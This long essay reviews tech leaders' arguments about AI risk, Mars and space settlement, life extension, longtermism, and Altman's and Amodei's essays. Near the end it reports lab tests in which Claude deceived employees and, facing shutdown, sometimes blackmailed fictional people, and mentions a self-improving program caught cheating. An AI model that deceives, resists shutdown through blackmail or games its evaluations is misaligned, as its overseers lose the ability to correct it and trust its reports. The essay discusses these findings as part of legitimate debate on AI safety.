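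Nobody knows whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by that much, or at all. Andreessen avoids the calculation because he has already put the risk at zero, so his conclusion depends entirely on the toaster argument. The word "murder" adds nothing to his case, because by that standard anyone who spends money on a holiday instead of malaria nets is also a murderer.

Andreessen says a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" has gone by names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", though he also says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Instead of citations, he lists "patron saints", including John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus replied that he was a techno-optimist too, and that this meant working on the risks, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

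### The fear of tyranny

Andreessen accepts one common worry, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks existing laws already forbid nearly everything they might do with it, and that defenders should use AI to stop them. He argues that banning AI would be futile because it is only "math and code". He thinks a world government would have to watch every computer to enforce a ban, which would leave no free society to protect. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest danger.

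This objection is strong against a ban on all AI, which few people had proposed, but much weaker against limits on the largest models. Those models need enormous data centres, which a government can find without inspecting people's laptops.

Peter Thiel, who helped fund Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s, has turned the same fear into a theory of history. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that a modern Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. Without the theology, his argument is that people terrified of extinction will accept any government that promises to prevent it. On this view, only a world government could keep that promise, and if it became tyrannical, it would have no rival to overthrow it.

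Thiel is warning that a remedy for existential risk could be as bad as the risk itself, because a permanent world tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Some of the people he criticises would agree that this is possible. The weak step in his argument is the one from fear to world government. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which Bill Joy cited as a precedent, came from frightened governments that remained separate. After the warnings of 2023, Britain held a summit and the European Union added rules to a bill. Thiel's Antichrist, like Musk's demon, makes the danger vivid without showing that it is likely.

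### Leaving safety to the developers

Other executives have been less philosophical, mostly saying that their industry will take care of the problem. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He compared it to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might crash, and said that nobody would have built a plane if people had concentrated on safety first. The comparison works for most AI products. Engineers made flying safer by studying crashes, each of which killed the people on one plane. But a loss of control over AI might not allow a second attempt, as Musk told the US governors in 2017.

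Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, took the danger more seriously in February 2023, when he told *CBS Mornings* that runaway AI would be "a real problem". He proposed starting with uses in which people are "unquestionably" in charge. That becomes harder as companies sell agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step. By June he was telling *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. He had grown up in a part of the world that the industrial revolution reached late, and he hoped that AGI would bring abundance to all eight billion people. This hope explains why he wants AGI, but it does not show that AGI will be safe.

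Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Amodei could agree, since he also estimates that a good outcome is much more likely, but people who share this forecast can still disagree about how much caution is needed.

Zuckerberg has changed his reasons more than any of the other executives. In April 2024 he said that nothing the industry would work on in the next year came near an existential risk, a modest forecast that others could check. In July 2025 he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about what it made open source. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that the technology might soon be too powerful to leave open to the world.

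In August 2026, Zuckerberg predicted in *The Future is for Everyone* that superintelligence would arrive within a few years. He had previously argued that AI systems were too weak to be dangerous, but he now thought the greatest danger was that one entity would control them, so he wanted to spread the technology widely. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would start releasing some open models again, beginning with Muse Glimmer, and that its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

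Zuckerberg also asked why people who believe AI will make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. This is a fair question for the heads of rival labs, and the usual answer, that someone less careful would otherwise build it first, has not held up well in Musk's case. Zuckerberg again cited history as evidence, writing that people had feared every great advance and that each time more of them had ended up sharing in prosperity, health and freedom. His remedy also assumes that wide access balances power. That may be true when the danger is a monopoly, but if the danger is that one user in a million wants to make a pathogen, giving everyone a more capable model makes it worse.

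On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg (2026) argued in a post on X that no joint slowdown was necessary. He reasoned that people will not want agents that disobey them, so a lab that neglects alignment will lose customers, and that labs also face lawsuits if their models cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to do the same. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) summarised his position as leaving each company responsible for its own technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

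This is a better argument than the one about planes because it describes a mechanism. Customers do punish a product that ignores their instructions, but only if they notice, and an agent that obeys its owner perfectly may still harm someone else, as a hacker's agent would. A lawsuit requires a court and a company that can pay, and no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions. The delay to Muse is a different kind of evidence because Meta lost time in a race, although outsiders have only Zuckerberg's word for the reason. He also urged other labs to follow Meta in committing most of their computing power to serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the process behind Bostrom's intelligence explosion, so Zuckerberg now shares at least one of the fears he called hysterical in 2016.

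### Measuring the optimism

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) of the University of Cambridge tried to measure how common such reasoning is among people who run or finance AI companies, which pointing out gaps in a few famous texts can't show. He used critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how the wording of a text supports or challenges power.

He first listed 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading generative AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. He then collected 32 book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. Seven of the 19 had written enough on the subject, according to a formula that combined word count with the number of publication dates, and he kept two texts by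 each. The resulting 14 texts include both of Andreessen's but none by Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang or Nadella.

The doctrine he looked for is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. It has four parts: seeing such problems as technical ones, looking for a single fix, ranking technology above every other remedy, and a quasi-religious faith in its power. He labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted these beliefs, along with the ways in which authors responded to concerns about AI. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave double weight to the ones he considered most central or forceful. Two scores follow from the totals:

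adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it

balance = the smaller total ÷ the sum of both

In his example, a text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance ranges from zero, which means the text is entirely one-sided, to one half.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were extreme in their one-sided support, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main driver of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged some risk, then justified it, played it down or proposed a solution, often a technical one. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no concerns.

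The scores are useful for comparing the kinds of sentence authors write, but they can't show that anyone's trust in technology is excessive. A true sentence about what vaccines achieved could count towards the doctrine just as a false one about AI would. Answering a concern with a counter-argument also adds a point, however good the argument is, so an author who gave excellent reasons for thinking AI safe would score as more doctrinaire than one who gave none.

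Pérez-Urbina also found that five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their first text and their second. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, leaned slightly against it in a 2020 article on why AI needs regulation, and strongly towards it in 2025, when he wrote about a "golden age of innovation". As Pérez-Urbina cautions, two texts per author are too few to easily tell whether someone changed their mind or was writing for a different occasion. He is less careful about the pause letter, which 18 of the 19 people did not sign, and takes this as a sign that they rejected the concern with safety. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among the 18, and all three signed the statement on extinction two months later.

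Pérez-Urbina explicitly declines to make claims about how the texts affect audiences, and his study is not evidence that they do. He bases his claim that these people shape policy and public ideas of what is possible on the positions they hold. Testing that claim would require tracing an argument from the manifesto into speeches, bills or opinion polls. It would also require a different set of texts, because the study's 750-word minimum excludes posts on social media, where Musk has issued many of his warnings and where Zuckerberg rejected the slowdown.

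## Plans for settling space and escaping death

Marc Andreessen thinks technology can solve every material problem on Earth. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos also want to use it to settle people permanently in space. Musk mainly argues that humanity needs a second home in case it loses Earth, while Bezos argues that a growing civilisation will run short of energy on one planet. Several technology investors, reportedly including Bezos, have also funded research on reversing ageing.

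### A backup on Mars

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, the text of a 2016 talk to a space congress in Mexico, Musk described two possible futures. In one, people stay on Earth forever and some disaster eventually wipes them out, though he had no particular disaster in mind. In the other, they settle another planet. He chose Mars because he thought Venus was too hot, Mercury too close to the Sun and the moons of Jupiter too far away. The settlement would have to sustain itself, because a colony that needed supplies from Earth would die out soon after the people on Earth did.

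The Apollo programme spent $100 billion to $200 billion in today's money to put 12 people on the Moon, so Musk estimated that a ticket to Mars by traditional methods would cost $10 billion. He wanted to cut that 50,000-fold to $200,000, about the price of a typical American house. Most of the saving would come from reusing the rockets. A seat from Los Angeles to Las Vegas can cost $43, he said, but would cost $500,000 if the airline threw the plane away after each flight. The rest would come from refuelling ships in orbit, using methane as fuel, and making more of it on Mars from ice and carbon dioxide.

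Musk thought a self-sustaining city on Mars would need a million people. At 100 people per ship, that is 10,000 trips, and Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey only once every 26 months. He therefore imagined a fleet of 1,000 ships and expected the job to take 40 to 100 years from the first voyage. Each trip would also need three to five tanker flights to refuel the ship in orbit, which adds another 30,000 to 50,000 launches. By March 2026, SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches in total.

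Musk has repeatedly postponed the first Mars landing, and the expected wait is now longer than it was in 2016. According to Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*, he proposed that year to land an empty capsule by 2018, and a year later suggested 2022 for Starship, the giant rocket he was designing for the purpose. In August 2025 SpaceX was aiming for 2026, as *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?* reported. In July 2026 Musk planned to have people on Mars within five years, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. By December he hoped for an uncrewed landing in five to six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

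Missed dates don't show that the plan is impossible, and Musk has done things that many engineers doubted. SpaceX has reflown one of its Falcon 9 boosters 34 times, and NASA found that the first version of that rocket cut the cost of reaching orbit by about 85%. But that is only about a sevenfold reduction, and Musk needs a 50,000-fold reduction for a much longer trip. Starship has now reached orbit, but Jones (2026) reported in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it could complete its missions to the Moon and Mars.

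In February 2026 Musk put building a city on the Moon ahead of building one on Mars. According to Kommersant, his reason was that the Moon city might take less than 10 years and the Mars city more than 20. In 2016 he had argued against the Moon because it is small, airless and poor in resources. Those drawbacks remain, but the change makes more sense commercially. SpaceX wants to build satellites on the Moon, and an investment manager told Fortune (2026) that a two-day trip there felt "much more palatable" than waiting 26 months for a chance to launch to Mars.

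SpaceX has made the extinction argument part of its share offering. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company offers investors "species-level redundancy" and says it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. It has also warned investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Musk will receive a billion extra shares if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars while he still works there. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, valued the award at $165 billion and thought SpaceX might have designed it partly to excite buyers. If the first ship lands in 2031 and his 2016 estimate is right, Musk, who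 was born in 1971, will be at least about 100 when he receives the shares.

### Living there

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Mars is a terrible place to live. It has too much radiation, too little gravity, almost no air and poisonous soil.

Some of these problems are easier to solve than others. A person on the surface would receive roughly 100 times the natural radiation people get on Earth, but a few metres of soil overhead would block most of it. The poison consists of perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid, and settlers could wash them out of soil they wanted to farm. Gravity, at 38% of Earth's, is a harder problem. A self-sustaining city would have to raise healthy children, and nobody knows whether a child could develop normally in such low gravity, because people have spent long periods only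 in full gravity or in none.

SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond* plays down the cold and the thin air on Mars: "It is a little cold, but we can warm it up." The usual proposal is to release frozen carbon dioxide, which would thicken the atmosphere and trap heat. The planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards calculated in 2018 that the accessible carbon dioxide would only about triple the air pressure, to roughly 2% of Earth's, so settlers would still need pressure suits. They would also need fuel to return to Earth, and Scientific American pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated the machinery for making it on Mars.

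Becker's best argument is that even on the day the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck, Earth was a better place to live than Mars is now. Some mammals survived the impact and its aftermath, but no mammal could survive a few minutes on Mars without equipment. Anyone able to build a sealed city on Mars could build one under a mountain on Earth for far less money, and its inhabitants could go outside once the dust from an impact settled.

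This weakens the case for Mars but does not defeat it. A second planet is valuable because it is far away. An enemy army or an infected visitor could reach a bunker in Switzerland, but the six-month voyage to Mars would serve as a long quarantine.

How much a Mars city would help depends on what is likely to kill everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave rough estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: one in a million from an asteroid or comet, one in 10,000 from all natural causes together, one in 30 from an engineered pandemic and one in 10 from AI. If a Mars city would survive every natural disaster and every pandemic but not a hostile superintelligence, it would lower the combined risk on Ord's figures from about 13% to 10%. Nearly all of this large benefit would come from surviving pandemics, and hardly any from surviving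 the asteroids that SpaceX mentions to investors. The city would also have to be self-sufficient before the disaster, and on Musk's 2016 timetable it would not be until the 2070s or later.

Musk has warned about AI more than any other danger, and Mars is a poor refuge from it. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that Musk once told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that people would need somewhere to go if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them to Mars.

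### Bezos and a trillion people

Bezos, who founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, thinks people should settle in huge rotating cylinders in space rather than on planets. He presented the idea in Washington in 2019, reviving a proposal by the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill. The cylinders would have farms and towns on the inside, and their rotation would press people against the inner wall much as gravity holds them to the ground. A cylinder six kilometres across would have to turn about once every two minutes to match Earth's gravity. Matching Earth's gravity would remove one of Becker's most serious objections to Mars.

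Each cylinder would hold a million people or more. Bezos imagined a trillion people in the solar system, which would take up to a million cylinders, and thought a population that large would include a thousand Einsteins and a thousand Mozarts. Heavy industry would move into space, and Earth would become a pleasant place to live and visit. Talent also needs schooling, which weakens the point about Einsteins. By SpaceX's count, more than three billion people now have no internet connection, presumably including some future physicists.

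His main argument is arithmetical. If energy use grows by 3% a year, he said, people will have to cover the whole of Earth with solar cells within a few centuries, so they must either expand into space or accept rationing. The time until growth reaches a given limit is:

years = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of energy. Covering all the land and sea with solar cells that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would yield about 19,000 trillion watts, or 950 times as much. If energy use grew 3% a year, it would double every 23 years and reach that limit in about 230 years. The table extends this calculation.

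| Limit | Watts | Years at 3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells over all of Earth | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 230 | 690 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1,030 | 3,070 |
| Every star in the Milky Way | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 1,860 | 5,530 |

Bezos is right about the first row, but Becker objects that, by the same arithmetic, moving into space only postpones the limit. At 3% growth, people would be using all of the Sun's output within about 1,000 years and would need the whole galaxy's some 830 years after that. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light could not reach most of it in those 830 years. SpaceX promises investors both a "perpetually expanding" civilisation and one that harnesses the full output of its star, but a civilisation already using all of that output could not keep expanding within its own solar system.

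Growth in energy use therefore has to stop at some point, and Bezos's choice between expansion and rationing is a choice about when it stops. Eight hundred more years of growth would still be worth having, if people could get it. But the 3% rate is an assumption, and world energy use has grown more slowly in recent decades. Living standards can also rise without that much growth when people get more from each unit of energy, as they did when they replaced incandescent bulbs with LEDs.

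### Longer lives

MIT Technology Review's *Tech billionaires are making a risky bet with humanity’s future* (2025) lists merging with a superintelligence and becoming immortal, or nearly so, among the ambitions that Altman, Bezos, Musk and others roughly share. The companies they have financed have more modest goals. In 2006, Peter Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, a charity for research on ageing. Altman later put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to healthy life. Altos Labs opened in 2022 with $3 billion, reportedly including money from Bezos.

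Retro and Altos both work on cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes turns an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. If researchers switch the genes on only briefly, a skin cell can lose some signs of age and remain a skin cell, but if they leave the genes on too long, it stops being a skin cell and may form a tumour. The method has lengthened the lives of mice with a disease that makes them age prematurely. Researchers would have to follow patients for decades to find out whether it lengthens human lives.

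People would still die even if medicine stopped aging completely. An American in their early twenties has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents, violence and drugs. If everyone kept that risk forever, the average person would live about 1,000 years, and half would be dead within 700. Becker sees these projects as a quasi-religious attempt to escape biological limits. That description fits the talk of merging with machines better than it fits Retro, whose goal of ten extra years of life is the kind of thing people already want from medicine.

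### Longtermism and the jackpot

In August 2022 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism. Musk recommended it on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". The two views do overlap, because longtermists want to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, and Musk had argued years earlier for settling Mars to guard against extinction. The trillion people Bezos envisions would give longtermists more lives to protect, though his plan comes from O'Neill. Life extension is the least connected to longtermism, because it mainly benefits people who are already alive.

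That same month, David Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* criticized longtermism for what it allows rich people to ignore. He took the name from novels by William Gibson, in which guilty survivors use "the jackpot" to refer to the droughts, failed harvests and diseases that killed 80% of humanity over several decades. Karpf argued that a longtermist would have to treat the jackpot as a minor setback, because the population recovers and the technology survives. In today's world it would kill 6.4 billion people, less than 1% of Bezos's trillion. Karpf thought Musk and Thiel expected their wealth to shield them from such a disaster, and feared they would treat it as "a promise, rather than a warning".

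His remedy is to care less about people the further in the future they live. At a discount of 1% a year, a death 50 years from now counts for about 0.6 of a death today, which many people might accept. But a death 750 years from now counts for only about 1/1,700 of one. It is hard to believe the implication that burying nuclear waste that would kill 1,000 people in 750 years does less harm than killing one person today.

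Karpf makes a stronger argument about MacAskill's example of a hiker who leaves broken glass on a path. MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether a child steps on the glass next week or in a century. Karpf replies that in a century many other people could have picked it up, so the responsibility gradually becomes shared. This is a good reason to leave some distant problems to later generations, but it does not apply to extinction, because there would be no later generations.

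Longtermists can also reply that they give full weight to the jackpot's 6.4 billion deaths, and that a collapse on that scale might be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Ord included both climate change and nuclear war in his list of risks. But Karpf is right that a strict longtermist with limited money would spend it on reducing a small chance of extinction before relieving poverty that is certain.

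Longtermism does not support every plan that founders attach to it. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom calculated that delay in settling space loses a vast number of potential lives. But because the stars will last for billions of years, he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that reasoning, a government that grounded Starship for a decade over a safety problem would have done almost no harm to the far future. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion Karpf feared, that a longtermist could call any government that held up Musk's rockets a moral abomination. Ord adds that spreading to other planets helps only against disasters that would not strike all of them at once.

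Musk's spending fits this reasoning poorly. He and Ord both rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity, yet in 2025 the businesses that now make up SpaceX put $12.7 billion of capital spending into AI and $3.8 billion into space.

Becker also argues that these visions divert attention from global warming, inequality and nuclear war, which he regards as political problems that technology cannot solve. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* found this argument convincing. Karpf gives the example of Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had co-founded a company for cancer research and was also building a clock to run for 10,000 years inside a mountain that Bezos owns. In 2011 Hillis said that the clock was the more important project, "more than cancer". The cancer company sold its assets in 2018 without a commercial product.

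But one man's priorities are weak evidence about a whole class of people, and the criticism doesn't fully apply to the space companies. SpaceX earns most of its revenue from Starlink, which sells internet access to about ten million subscribers, many of them in places that cables don't reach. Bezos, who finances the clock, also pledged $10 billion in 2020 to fight climate change and protect nature.

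## The long essays of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

Between September 2024 and June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published five essays on their personal websites about what AI would do to civilisation. The longest was about 20,000 words. Musk and Bezos presented their plans for space in talks, whereas these essays let readers check the reasons behind a chief executive's promises or warnings line by line.

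Altman often writes long essays about AI. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) called one of them typical of his futurism because it hyped AGI and OpenAI's closeness to it while playing down its arrival. Zeff added that the essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on next.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei explained that he usually talked about AI's risks rather than its benefits because market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could change the risks a great deal. He also thought that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI. He wrote about the benefits in this essay because he had decided that fear was not enough to motivate people. By January 2026 he was worried about complacency, and Axios reported that he wrote his next long essay to jar readers and provoke a public debate.

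### Altman's two essays

Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, on 23 September 2024. He predicted that AI would bring prosperity that would have seemed like magic to earlier generations, and wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days after publication would be March 2030, and five thousand would be June 2038.

Altman explained AI's progress so far in fifteen words, which the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces. He wrote that deep learning worked, that it improved predictably with scale, and that developers kept giving it more resources. He expected this to continue, so the main remaining task was supplying enough chips and energy. Without enough of them, he warned, AI would be scarce, countries would fight wars over it, and it would mostly serve the rich. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts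 "age of intelligence"*, he also thought that jobs would change more slowly than most people expect and that there would still be work for everyone.

The whole forecast depends on scaling continuing to work until AI surpasses people. Years of steady improvement are evidence that it will, but Altman gave no figures. His warning about war is less convincing. More chips would make AI less scarce, but they would not determine who owns the chips, and a government that fears a rival's data centres would not fear them less if there were more of them. The warning also supported the construction OpenAI wanted. The Algorithmic Bridge read the essay as a statement about technology, a message to investors and a piece of politics. In *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, McKay described the essay as conviction, while noting that the business professor Ethan Mollick had called it a possibly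 premature victory lap and TechCrunch had called it speculative.

In June 2025 Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, declaring that "the takeoff has started" but that living through it would feel manageable. Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with helping to popularise the term "singularity" in a 2005 book. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and people to essentially merge with computers around 2045.

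Altman bases his forecast on a series of feedback loops. Scientists already report that AI makes them two or three times as productive, and AI researchers can use it to build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. Robots may one day build more robots, chip factories and data centres, until intelligence costs little more than the electricity it uses. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think that many people today have fake jobs.

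Altman expects all this to be gentle because progress is a single smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponentials do look that way, but he also imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. If AI's capability doubles with each year's worth of research, a decade's work in one year would make it about a thousand times as capable, and a decade's work in the following month would do the same again. The doubling time would keep shrinking, so progress would not follow a single exponential, and people who had kept up during the first year might fall behind in the month after it.

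Altman ends by proposing to solve the alignment problem, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it. The gentle future he describes depends on solving alignment, but he defines the problem without saying how anyone will solve it, or what OpenAI should do if superintelligence arrives first. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term wishes, a problem companies have not fixed even though feeds are far simpler than superintelligence.

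Kahn (2025) accepted that Altman might be right about the takeoff but questioned whether it would be gentle. Kahn cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving program that its researchers caught trying to cheat. They detected the cheating easily but wrote that preventing it would take more work.

### Amodei's best case

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, if everything goes right. His central claim is that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into that time. He expects it to prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps to double the human lifespan to 150.

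Amodei uses an idea from economics to argue that a superintelligence would not transform the world in days. Extra intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Cells grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly.

In biology, however, he thinks intelligence is the scarce resource. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of bacteria's immune systems since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Since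 most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI scientists could work on them at once, and he guesses that this would make discoveries come at least ten times as fast.

The argument depends on the multiplier of ten, and the evidence for it is suggestive at best. A scientist who makes one great discovery also gets money, students and equipment, which help with the next one. Amodei's best example of AI in biology is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, but he admits that it is a narrow tool. He is careful about the upper limit, though, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments must follow others.

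Some of Amodei's numbers do not hold up when checked. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, short of the 95% or more that he thinks possible.

For poor countries, his "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from the $2,000 he gives for the region, and ignoring population growth, income would be only $5,000 after five years but about $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American level of about $75,000. To do that in ten years, a country would have to start above $12,000. India, at roughly $2,500, would reach about $15,500, which would be an extraordinary improvement in people's lives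 but only a fifth of the American level.

Amodei is less hopeful about politics, where he sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy or peace. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from adversaries, and offer AI's benefits to countries that joined. He thinks this could, with luck, lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment after the Cold War when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

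### A country of geniuses

In that essay Amodei summed up his definition of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He made the phrase the basis of a national security argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, and of a legislative programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June. Put together from the three essays, the argument runs as follows:

1. For about a decade, AI systems have improved predictably as developers added computing power and training.
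2. If this continues for another year or two, a model could be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks at anything a person can do through a computer.
3. The hardware that trained the model could then run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
4. The copies could work separately or together, so whoever controlled them would have something like a new country populated by geniuses.
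5. Such a country could dominate the world militarily, either for its owner or for itself.
6. Democracies should therefore get there first, keep advanced chips away from autocracies, and use the lead to make AI safe.

Amodei has some authority on the first premise, since he and his co-founders were among the first to document these "scaling laws". He writes that AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the best engineers he knows now hand it almost all their coding. He thinks it likely but not certain that the trend will continue, and says it may accelerate because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code.

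The country's population has grown without explanation, from "millions" of copies in 2024 to 50 million people in January 2026 and 100 million in June. Amodei may have reached 50 million by treating a million copies working at 50 times human speed as equivalent to 50 million people. But in January he also described the country as ten times as fast as everyone else, so that calculation would count speed twice.

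He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when this country appears in about 2027. He thinks a competent adviser would probably call it the most serious threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) noted that he did not say which threat of a century ago he meant.

The comparison makes an unfamiliar danger easy to picture, but a real country has a government that can give everyone orders. Rival companies rent out copies of their models to millions of customers, and those copies have no common purpose unless something gives them one. Amodei reasonably answers that AI companies train their models in similar ways and that most copies may descend from a handful of models, so a flaw in one could appear in all of them at once.

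The policy depends most on the fifth premise. Amodei explained at length why more intelligence would speed up biology, but he argues much less fully that it would win wars. He lists swarms of drones, automated surveillance, personalised propaganda and a "virtual Bismarck" to plan strategy, and suggests that AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. In June he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Those armies are about five centuries apart. At the tenfold rate he used for biology, a three-year lead would amount to about 30 years of progress, closer to the difference between the armies of 1914 and 1944. That would still be a large military advantage, but a country 30 years behind can deter an attack with the nuclear weapons it already has, unless AI really can disarm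 it.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why China and America could not both have a "country of geniuses". The January essay contains two answers. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. Even if the two sides balanced each other, an autocracy could use its AI to repress its own people, who would have no AI of their own to resist with.

### Five dangers and what to do about them

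*The Adolescence of Technology* is organised around five concerns about powerful AI: whether it has hostile goals of its own, whether terrorists could use it, whether a dictator or company could use it to seize power, whether it would put everyone out of work, and what other upheavals such fast change would cause. Amodei's evidence varies a lot between these concerns.

Amodei relies on laboratory tests to argue that AI could develop hostile goals. When Anthropic's researchers gave its model Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, Claude deceived employees. When they told Claude that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional people who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. The tests show that training can go wrong in unintended ways but not how often it will, and Amodei claims only that the risk is real and hard to remove.

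Amodei's argument about biological weapons starts from a passage by Bill Joy, whose 2000 essay warned that small groups would gain powers once reserved for states. Amodei adds that the people able to make a plague are mostly stable experts with careers to lose, while the disturbed people who might want to release one lack the skill, which AI could give them. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

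Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection, that unstable people may not have the patience for the months of laboratory work a biological attack would require. He answers that even a very rare motive will occur somewhere if enough people have the means. If one person in a hundred million would attempt such an attack in a given year, a billion users would include ten such people.

Amodei repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Andreessen had argued that comparative advantage would protect people. Amodei replies that if an AI is thousands of times as productive as a person, even the small cost of arranging a trade between them could make the trade not worthwhile.

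Amodei's first proposed remedies were cautious. In January he wanted laws requiring AI companies to publish their safety tests, tighter controls on chip exports, and higher taxes on the enormous fortunes he expected. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the essay a must-read, more for these remedies than for its warnings.

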